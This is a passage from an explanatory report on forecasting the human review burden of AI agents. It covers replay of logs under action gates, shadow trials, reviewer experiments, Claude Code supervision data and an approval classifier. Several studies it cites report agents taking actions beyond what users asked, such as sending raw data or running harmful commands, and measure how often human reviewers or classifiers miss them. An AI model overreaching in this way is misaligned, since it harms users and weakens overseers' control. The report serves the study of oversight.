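The safety margin also increases the amount of review needed at high targets. With a target of 85%, the margin raises the requirement on the development half to 90%, which is exactly the assumed success rate of the reviewers. The agents' accepted answers were less reliable than that, so only full or nearly full review could meet the requirement, and every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. With a target of 80%, Sonnet 5 had a lower bound of 85.6%, already above 85%, with 41.6% of cases reviewed. A test with more cases could use a smaller margin and would probably find that the agents could handle many more cases alone.

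The review burden also depends on what counts as success. About 22% of all runs had a serious flaw in how the agent reached its answer, even if the answer was right. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the share reviewed, averaged across all targets, rose from 53% to 70%. The share was then 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, and the gap between them had roughly halved.

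Sending every "missing data" or "ambiguous" answer to a person, whatever its confidence, might reduce the total amount of review. When the researchers tried this, the average share reviewed fell from 53.0% to 48.9%, because these answers were wrong more often than the others. They had expected the rule to waste time. A company could use both the type of answer and its confidence to decide what to review.

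### The assumed reviewer

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, so the 90% review success rate is an assumption, and the forecast of review burden depends heavily on it. If reviewers are less accurate, each review adds less to overall reliability, and reaching the same target takes more reviews.

| Assumed review success | GPT-5.4, share reviewed | Sonnet 5, share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
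| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review if the reviewers are perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs 27 points more if the reviewers are right 80% of the time. So the claim that equally accurate agents can differ greatly in review burden is much stronger when the reviewers are mediocre.

The break-even values are more useful than results based on a single assumed rate. To find one, a forecaster takes the lower bound for the accepted cases and calculates how well reviewers must do to make up the rest of the target. For Sonnet 5, this gives

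(0.76 − 0.704 × 0.795) / 0.296 = 67.7%

A hospital could use Sonnet 5's threshold if it were confident that its clinicians would get at least 68% of the escalated cases right. GPT-5.6-Luna's threshold requires 89%, so it would fail if reviewers were even slightly worse than assumed.

The hospital would have to measure this rate on the cases that the threshold escalates, which are probably harder than average for both people and the agent. A clinician who gets 90% of randomly chosen audits right might well get 75% of the escalated ones right, which would be high enough for Sonnet 5 but too low for GPT-5.4.

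The test also can't show whether a threshold will still work after the mix of cases changes, as it may have in the purchasing log, because the random split gives both halves the same mix. Chatrath and colleagues limit each result to the tested version of the agent and the population that the test cases represent. A company can recalculate from the saved runs if it changes only the target or the assumed reviewer, but it has to run the agent again if it changes the model, the harness or the tools.

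### When a person steps in midway

The saved runs could be reused for every threshold because the agent had already finished by the time its answer went to a clinician. Approvals and corrections during a run can change what the agent does next. If the refund agent tries to issue a payment at step four and a reviewer refuses, the agent might look up another order, ask the customer a question or try to make the payment some other way. A log of the original run, in which the payment went through, can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

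Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out what can be determined from such logs. Replay is exact as long as the new rule would have made the same decisions as the old one. It also works if the new rule stops the run, provided the company decides in advance how to count a stopped run. If the agent carries on after a refusal, the log gives only a range of possible results.

A company with logs from its own agent can forecast how many cases will reach a person at least once, because human review doesn't affect what the agent does until the first intervention. It can't forecast the number of interventions per case in the same way, because later interventions depend on what the agent does after the first.

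Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested this with 7,200 runs of an agent in an isolated command-line environment. They considered two automatic gates that refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. The looser gate would have intervened in 14% of runs and the stricter one in 41%. For each gate, they estimated the share of runs with a harmful action, meaning one that broke the environment's rules.

| Evidence | Harm with the looser gate | Harm with the stricter gate |
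|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Reruns from the point of refusal | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The limit for approval was 25%, and the log alone wasn't enough to determine whether either gate met it. The reruns correctly predicted that the stricter gate would pass and the looser one would fail. To allow reruns, the researchers had saved the state of the environment before every risky-looking step, so they could restore it, refuse the action and let the agent continue. Once the log existed, the reruns took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test just large enough to reach the same decisions.

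Treating every refusal as the end of the run underestimated harm under the looser gate, because it ignored the harm agents did on later attempts. The resulting estimate was 24.45%, just within the limit. Logs can also record that harm occurred but not when. Without the timing, the lowest harm limit the researchers could certify for a stopping rule rose from 6.4% to 15.9%, because they could not tell whether the rule would have stopped the run in time.

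A company with a resettable test copy of its systems could use the same method for human review, but each rerun would also take a reviewer's time. A simulated supervisor could replace the human reviewer. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor watches an agent in a simulated back office and may replace one irreversible action, after which the agent continues by itself. The test penalises the supervisor for letting a mistake through and for disrupting a run that would have succeeded. This measures whether an intervention helps, but the supervisor's attention and speed may be nothing like a person's.

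Old logs can also become useless when the agent's instructions or model change. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues told the agent about the gate in its instructions, it abandoned more runs than expected from the earlier logs. When they replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju similarly conclude that companies should measure each model's escalation behaviour before deploying it.

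### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an agent works on live cases, but its results have no effect and staff handle every case as before. This avoids the problem that past cases may no longer resemble the current work. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) recommends shadow mode to small and medium-sized companies because it exposes missing data, false escalations and employees' unrecorded correction work.

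Medicine has used this method for longer, under the name of silent trials. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted blocked kidneys in infants. It ranked a random affected infant above a random unaffected one 90% of the time on past data, but only 50% of the time on new patients, which is no better than chance. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the developers dealt with these problems, the model scored between 85% and 91% on two further sets of silent-trial data. This model was not an agent, but a refund agent could fail in the same way if the order form changed.

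Silent trials can also reveal that a test on past cases used information from the future. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running such trials at a hospital, gives the example of selecting past cases by criteria that nobody could have known at the time of the prediction. Business logs can contain such information too. At the delivery company SF Express, the audit software displayed the current code for who was liable for a damaged parcel, which an auditor might have changed while deciding the case. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Trace2Policy* that misreading these codes cut their system's accuracy from 90% to 70% in one round of development.

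The 22-day deployment at SF Express is close to a shadow trial. The system recommended whether to approve or reject appeals about liability, while auditors still decided all 3,349 cases. On the most recent week of test cases, it agreed with the auditors 76.8% of the time, but a system that approved every appeal would have agreed 74.6% of the time. If the auditors read the recommendations before deciding, some of the agreement may reflect the system's influence on them. The company would learn more from the appeals that auditors rejected, because a system that approved everything would get all of those wrong.

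The system relied on fixed rules, which Zha and colleagues had refined by studying its errors. When they let a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decide the 19.7% of that week's cases that the rules left open, agreement fell to 72.5%, lower than if every case had simply been approved. A company expecting the model to reduce its review burden would have found the problem before any customer received a wrong decision.

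A shadow trial can also test the alarm used to call a person. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on an automatic error checker for a working agent system. On its first live run, the checker raised a false alarm about star ratings that were legitimately repeated across about ten sources. The developers fixed the problem that day; otherwise the alarm would have gone off daily. The checker then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is encouraging, but 26 days is too short to rule out an alarm rate of one day in nine, and the absence of alarms doesn't show that the checker would detect a real error.

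Shadow trials lack common standards. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by its researchers found that hospitals differ widely in how they run silent trials and what they measure. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) is a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and agents. It lists evidence to collect before an agent leaves shadow mode, including how often the agent agrees with people and how often it declines to answer, but leaves each organisation to set its own pass marks.

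For review burden, shadow mode is best at estimating how many cases the agent would escalate and how often staff would disagree with it. Shadow mode also takes staff time. If the refund agent disagreed with clerks on 8% of 10,000 refunds, spending 12 minutes on each disagreement would take 160 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 200 disagreements would take 40 hours and give a fair idea of how often each side was right.

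In a shadow trial, staff still carry out the real work, so the agent never faces the consequences of its own actions. In a long chat, for example, the customer replies to the clerk's message instead of the agent's. After the first disagreement between the agent and the clerk, a shadow trial, like a log of past cases, can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted.

### A small live release

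To see complete cases, the company has to let the agent handle some of them. *CARE* (2026) describes testing a customer-service agent in stages, starting with simulated cases. The team then inspects the saved runs, because a run can end correctly and still contain a bad reply or a policy breach. Next, the new and old agents split the live traffic, and the team compares customer satisfaction and watches the escalation rate. Escalation is a secondary measure because handing a case to a person is sometimes the right result.

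Salesforce released its own support agent to only 10% of logged-in customers in the first week. That produced fewer than 150 conversations, few enough for staff to read them all. A release this small can expose common faults before they do much damage, but it gives little evidence about rare ones. Even if 150 conversations had gone perfectly, the failure rate could still have been 2%.

A company can also begin with an agent that only makes suggestions, then automate the kinds of action that operators reliably accept. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports that suggestions for routine procedures were already reliable, while written messages to customers limited further automation. In a live comparison with operators working alone, selective automation cut operator time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds.

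Live trials can also correct staffing forecasts that assume each escalation will take as long to handle as before. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compared a new customer-support agent with an older bot for eight days. The share of work escalated to an operator fell by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but operator time per customer fell by only 30.4%. If operators spent all of that time on escalations, each one took about a third longer on average than before, probably because the new agent had handled the easier ones. A manager who multiplied the new escalation rate by the old handling time would have budgeted about 25% too few hours.

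## Experiments on human reviewers

To forecast review burden, an organisation has to know how long a review takes and how often reviewers are right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right. Experiments suggest that people miss too many hidden errors for 90% to be a safe assumption.

### Checking finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They could read the agent's steps, look at its screenshots and search the web themselves.

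Participants reviewed half of the answers with the standard log of the agent's steps, and the other half with the log plus a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the evidence. They judged 73% of answers correctly with the log alone and 77% with the checklist. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and that the improvement came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the checklist than without it (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

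People can notice an agent's error and still end up with a wrong answer. In an earlier experiment, 12 people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten got it wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and guessed it. Three people noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right answer.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that passed the supplied checks. For example, a program that totalled members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

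Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged back-to-back classes. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to repair the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. Participants went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only by rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 of those they recognised it. The main difficulty was thinking of the right test, such as entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the total came to zero. Participants usually acted on the evidence once they had it, unlike the agents in the failed runs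 that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied.

### Review time and total time

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues timed each review until the participant gave a verdict. Reviews took 233 seconds on average with the standard log and 221 with the checklist. These times don't include correcting the agent's work, and a timer that turned red after five minutes probably shortened them. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, so the agent may have saved little work on some questions.

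Dissanayake and colleagues timed the whole task, including instructing the agent and fixing its code. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They spent some of the extra five minutes on repairs, so the gap overstates how much longer a careful review takes. But a company that timed its reviewers without measuring their accuracy would think those who missed defects were more efficient.

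*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers carried out 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. AI was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer in total with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Staff estimates of review time may be just as unreliable.

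The 19% reflects the review burden together with time spent writing prompts and waiting, and any time AI saved. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the developers' time. On a two-hour task, the average length in the trial, that comes to about 11 minutes.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers than before declined to take part, as they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed also said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial did not measure review time separately. Some developers found it hard to report their time because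 they did other work while an agent was running. Any company whose reviewers record their own time would have the same problem.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a trial on working code reviewers at Meta, who spent 5.5% longer looking at a code change when the system also showed them an AI-written patch responding to their comments. They felt responsible for checking the patch too. The increase disappeared when Meta collapsed the patch for reviewers and showed it in full only to the code's author.

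AI help can also make checking more demanding. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that an AI assistant increased the mental load of understanding code for programmers of all experience levels. This was probably because they had to compare the assistant's output with their own understanding while still reading the code.

### Summaries, evidence links and step logs

Before building the checklist interface, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary with 12 people. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The list took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer, against six and a half for each of the others. The comparison is rough because participants were thinking aloud as they worked and each kind of summary was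 tested on different questions.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because it can show a sensible sequence of steps without revealing that the agent did one of them badly.

More information helped reviewers in an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per interface, approved or refused actions by an office agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor. The user had allowed it to send only summary totals, but the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier.

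| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers more facts, which also more than doubled the time they took. Organising those facts saved about five seconds per decision compared with the full log. It may also have prevented some unsafe approvals, but the estimated effect ranged from a 20 percentage point fall to a 4 point rise. The summaries in this experiment were always correct, but the software that would have to produce them detected 89% of violations in a separate test, so reviewers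 in practice would sometimes get no warning.

The value of better evidence depends on how common unsafe requests are. If 1% of 10,000 requests were unsafe, giving reviewers the organised evidence instead of the short description would stop about 31 more of the 100 unsafe ones. It would also lead reviewers to refuse about 580 more legitimate requests and add about 47 hours of review, if we treat the median times as averages. A company might accept the extra refusals and review time for large payments but not for routine file changes.

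Watching an agent work can also make people more cautious. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often avoided these designs by stopping the task, which leaves someone else to finish it. They also focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Rules and plans approved in advance

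A company could try to reduce approvals by having people settle routine decisions beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action and another relied on an AI reviewer. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule allowed the action, required the agent to ask first, or forbade it.

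The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but total time did not reliably fall once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. A forecast based on the number of prompts would have predicted 39% less work.

The rules also gave weaker protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then they usually approved the excessive actions. This group faced 245 such actions, and 148 went through, 133 of them with a person's approval. The share it blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the rules.

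Approving a plan in advance has a similar weakness. Magentic-UI let people edit its plan before it started, but they could not know then that the agent would be unable to find the price of a child's ticket. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite He and colleagues (2025), who found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately.

### Approval fatigue

The evidence that people tire of approvals comes mostly from observation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents working with files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem, and some users had switched it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Users also commonly complained that prompts showed a command but not its effects. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Anthropic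 and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a central weakness of approving actions one at a time.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that a long series of approvals may reflect habit or pressure to deliver as well as fatigue. Such a series therefore does not prove that the reviewer is tired.

The approval experiments were too short to measure fatigue over a working day. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and those in Yan's answered at most 18 prompts. The decline in attention that Turan modelled therefore remains an assumption. Yan's results show that fewer prompts do not always lead to better decisions.

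A run of good results may weaken attention even when the reviewer isn't tired. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This evidence is weak because the second figure comes from six people. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers between tasks, and between working with and without AI, but none of these experiments tested rotation.

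### What lower review success does to a forecast

A catch rate is not the same as a review success rate, because the agent has already got some of the escalated cases right. Let a be the share of those cases that were right before review, s the chance that the reviewer leaves a right result right, and d the chance that the reviewer finds and repairs an error. Then

review success rate = a × s + (1 − a) × d

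In Chatrath and colleagues' clinical test, about 55% of the answers sent for review were already right. If reviewers never made a right answer wrong and fixed 39% of the errors, as in the coding experiment, the review success rate would be 73%. If they instead caught 54% of the errors, as in the web experiment, and fixed every error they caught, it would be 79%. To reach 90%, they would have to find and fix 78% of the errors. Reviewers using Hossain and colleagues' best interface came close, refusing 76% of unsafe requests, but refusing an action is easier than fixing a result.

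These experiments used different tasks from the clinical test, so the calculation gives only a plausible range. The next table applies that range to a hypothetical agent that handles 70% of its 10,000 cases without review and gets 84% of those right. Overall reliability is the average of the accuracy on unreviewed and reviewed cases, weighted by each group's share of the total.

| Review success rate | Overall reliability | Wrong results |
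|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.8% | 1,420 |
| 80% | 82.8% | 1,720 |
| 70% | 79.8% | 2,020 |

If the true rate is 70% instead of 90%, there are 600 more wrong results. At 30 minutes each, correcting them adds 300 hours of work if staff find them all.

Escalating more cases might not solve the problem. If reviewers get 70% of cases right, passing them another case improves reliability only when the agent has less than a 70% chance of getting it right. The agent averages 84% on the cases it keeps, so reviewers would be less likely than the agent to get many of them right.

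### From short sessions to trained staff

Trained staff would probably catch more errors than most of these participants. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. At a refund company, a clerk who knows the refund policy may therefore be a better reviewer than someone who has used many agents.

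Feedback may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the increase. Participants remained about as confident as before, so a company shouldn't rely on reviewers to report when they are unsure. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been more serious.

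The experiments also included far more errors than most routine work. In two of them, half of the answers or requests were bad, and the agent's first attempt was faulty in two thirds of the coding tasks. These rates are not far from that in the clinical test, where about 45% of the escalated answers were wrong. But an auditor checking refunds that the agent completed alone would find an error in only about one case in fifty. Dissanayake and colleagues cite older research in which reliable automation led people to monitor it less, so auditors may catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did.

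The effects of changing an interface probably carry over to other workplaces better than the catch rates do. A company that has not tested its own reviewers should calculate its forecast with review success rates of 70%, 80% and 90%. It could measure its auditors' catch rate by planting errors in their work. With fifty planted errors, it could measure a catch rate of around 80% to within about 11 percentage points. But the refund company's auditors see only about nine real errors a month, so adding fifty at once would make errors far more common than usual. Planting about four a month for a year would keep the test closer to normal work.

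## Field data from coding agents

Companies that run coding agents have records of millions of real sessions, whereas experiments usually observe each reviewer for about an hour. Unlike experimenters, though, the companies usually don't know which results were wrong. Software is still the best source of field data, because it accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API (the service customers use to build their own agents) and code changes leave a permanent history.

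### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, which it could not reliably link into sessions. Sampling by call also gives long jobs more weight, since an agent that makes 500 calls appears 500 times as often as one that makes a single call.

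Claude classified the data, including how complex each task was and whether a person was involved. Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, so they validated the labels on internal data where they could. Claude sometimes labeled API calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the estimate that 73% of calls had a person in the loop is probably too high. However, customers may also review results later, in ways Anthropic can't see.

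A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so for most turns the user had little time to do anything else before Claude needed a reply. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. These figures are running times, so they aren't comparable with METR's time horizons.

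Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

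Approvals and interruptions measure different kinds of burden. The software's settings determine how many approvals it requests, and each one takes time even if the agent makes no mistakes. Users decide for themselves when to interrupt, often to correct the agent. They have to watch the agent to interrupt at the right moment, and the logs don't record this monitoring.

Suppose a one-minute turn includes six approvals of five seconds each. Switching them off saves 30 seconds. If interruptions then rise from 5% to 9% of turns and take two minutes each, they add about five seconds per turn. Logged review time would fall by about 25 seconds per turn, but a user who now watches the whole minute would spend more time supervising than before. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may instead be taking on harder tasks.

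Users interrupt Claude for reasons besides correcting mistakes. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7% they had enough help to continue alone. When Claude stopped by itself, it was asking for credentials or access in 12% of cases and for approval in 11%. A more capable model might still have to ask for both.

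Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that Claude needed less help to get better results, but the amount of work in a session can vary. If staff also started 64% more sessions, their total number of interventions stayed the same.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides an outside check on Anthropic's findings, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked questions more often than people interrupted it.

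Interruptions were a small part of the correction work. After about 46% of turns, users waited for Claude to finish and then corrected it, rejected the result or reported a failure. A company that counted only interruptions would miss roughly nine in ten user objections. A language model labelled these objections, and developers who publish their logs are probably not typical. Across all the agents in the data, only 59% of the code they wrote ended up in users' commits, mostly because users chose not to keep the rest.

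### A classifier in place of the approver

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which a classifier takes over approvals from users, who had been accepting 93% of them. The classifier had a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 recorded actions from Anthropic's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Those 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed.

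Anthropic called the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed each action carefully. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans and published a comparison with human approvers. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic had replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

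Only six testers refused a command that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is field-like evidence for the fatigue that Turan had to assume, but Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands from the start. Some of the decline may be because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers had less to lose, too, because they weren't working on their own projects. In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants refused 45% of unsafe requests even when they saw only a short description, perhaps partly because unsafe requests were far more common there.

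Anthropic's August update gives no live rate of false blocks or misses, so it is unclear whether live results matched the original test. The closest figures come from sessions in May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This difference favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the figures exclude unflagged sessions.

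At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions had at least one blocked action. If each session had about 26 checked actions, a false-block rate of 0.4% would produce that result even if none were dangerous, so the figure does not show how many blocks were correct. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81%. The miss rate evidently depends heavily on the cases, so a company should measure it on the kinds of actions its own agents take.

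Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of permission prompts, so they don't approve everything by reflex. Asking a few larger questions may use their attention better than asking many small ones. Many users had already reduced the prompts themselves, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users at business customers that adopted auto mode also produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone can review before merging. Fewer approvals during the agent's work can therefore mean more review afterwards.

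### Which pull requests projects accept

GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Most research on the quality of these pull requests uses older data. For example, Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The merge rates below are calculated from the published counts.

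| Author | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |

The differences between agents are larger than the difference between agents and people, so an average for "AI code" is of little use to a company choosing one agent. The table isn't a fair ranking of the agents, because users gave them different tasks in different projects. The revert rates are also rough, because Kraishan looked for mentions of a revert in the messages of later changes to each pull request's most-edited file. This method misses rewrites whose messages don't mention a revert, and it may count reverts of somebody else's work on the same file.

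A high merge rate can also reflect light review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes by coding agents. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The most accepting projects merged 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of those merged fixes had no independent review.

Rejections are also a poor measure of agent failure. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) classified 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand. About 36% were clear agent failures, 31% had other causes, such as duplicates or inactivity, and 33% had too little evidence to determine the cause. A forecaster who treated every rejection as an agent failure would overcount failures by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.8, depending on how many of the unclear cases were failures.

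Even an accepted change may need work before it is merged. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Projects accepted 83.8% of them and merged 54.9% of the accepted ones without further changes, so only 46% of the total were merged as submitted.

### Repairs after the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one. They found such a fix within 30 days for 4.5% of merged agent pull requests. In the same projects and period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. A language model checked most of the candidate fixes, and a human recheck found that about 90% of those it accepted were genuine.

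More fixes did not necessarily mean more repair work for people. The agent that did the original work opened 69.6% of the fixes to it, and people opened 27.4%. Based on the published counts, people opened about 16 fixes per 1,000 merged agent pull requests and about 24 per 1,000 merged human ones. A fix written by the agent can take a person less time, but someone may still have had to notice the fault, instruct the agent and review the repair.

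Longer studies differ on how much maintenance agents' code needs. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 projects for about a year. People and agents later changed or removed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but the rate of changes to correct faults was 46% higher for agent-written lines. Maintenance of agents' code was also about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points in the share of changes that a project merged without review. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that more review would have prevented the extra work.

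Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show how easily such results can change with the method of analysis. They analysed 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that Devin's code needed changes sooner than people's. When they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together, only three did. They also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrections depended on how one classifies the reason for a change.

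People made most of the later changes to agents' code under every counting method Rahman and colleagues used. This is compatible with agents opening most of the direct fixes, since later changes also include new features and routine updates. A forecast of correction work should exclude those features and updates, because staff would have had to do much of that work whoever wrote the original code.

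### Review time and the growing queue

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of what happens to reviewers. It covers 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software firm, whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

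The company kept up largely by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. After the change, there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and skipped about 99. The number of pull requests reviewed by people therefore more than doubled, while the number that no person reviewed increased ninefold.

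Many of the extra reviews were brief. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read the code without commenting, but the pattern fits Bartolucci and Vivo's calculation that overloaded reviewers check less.

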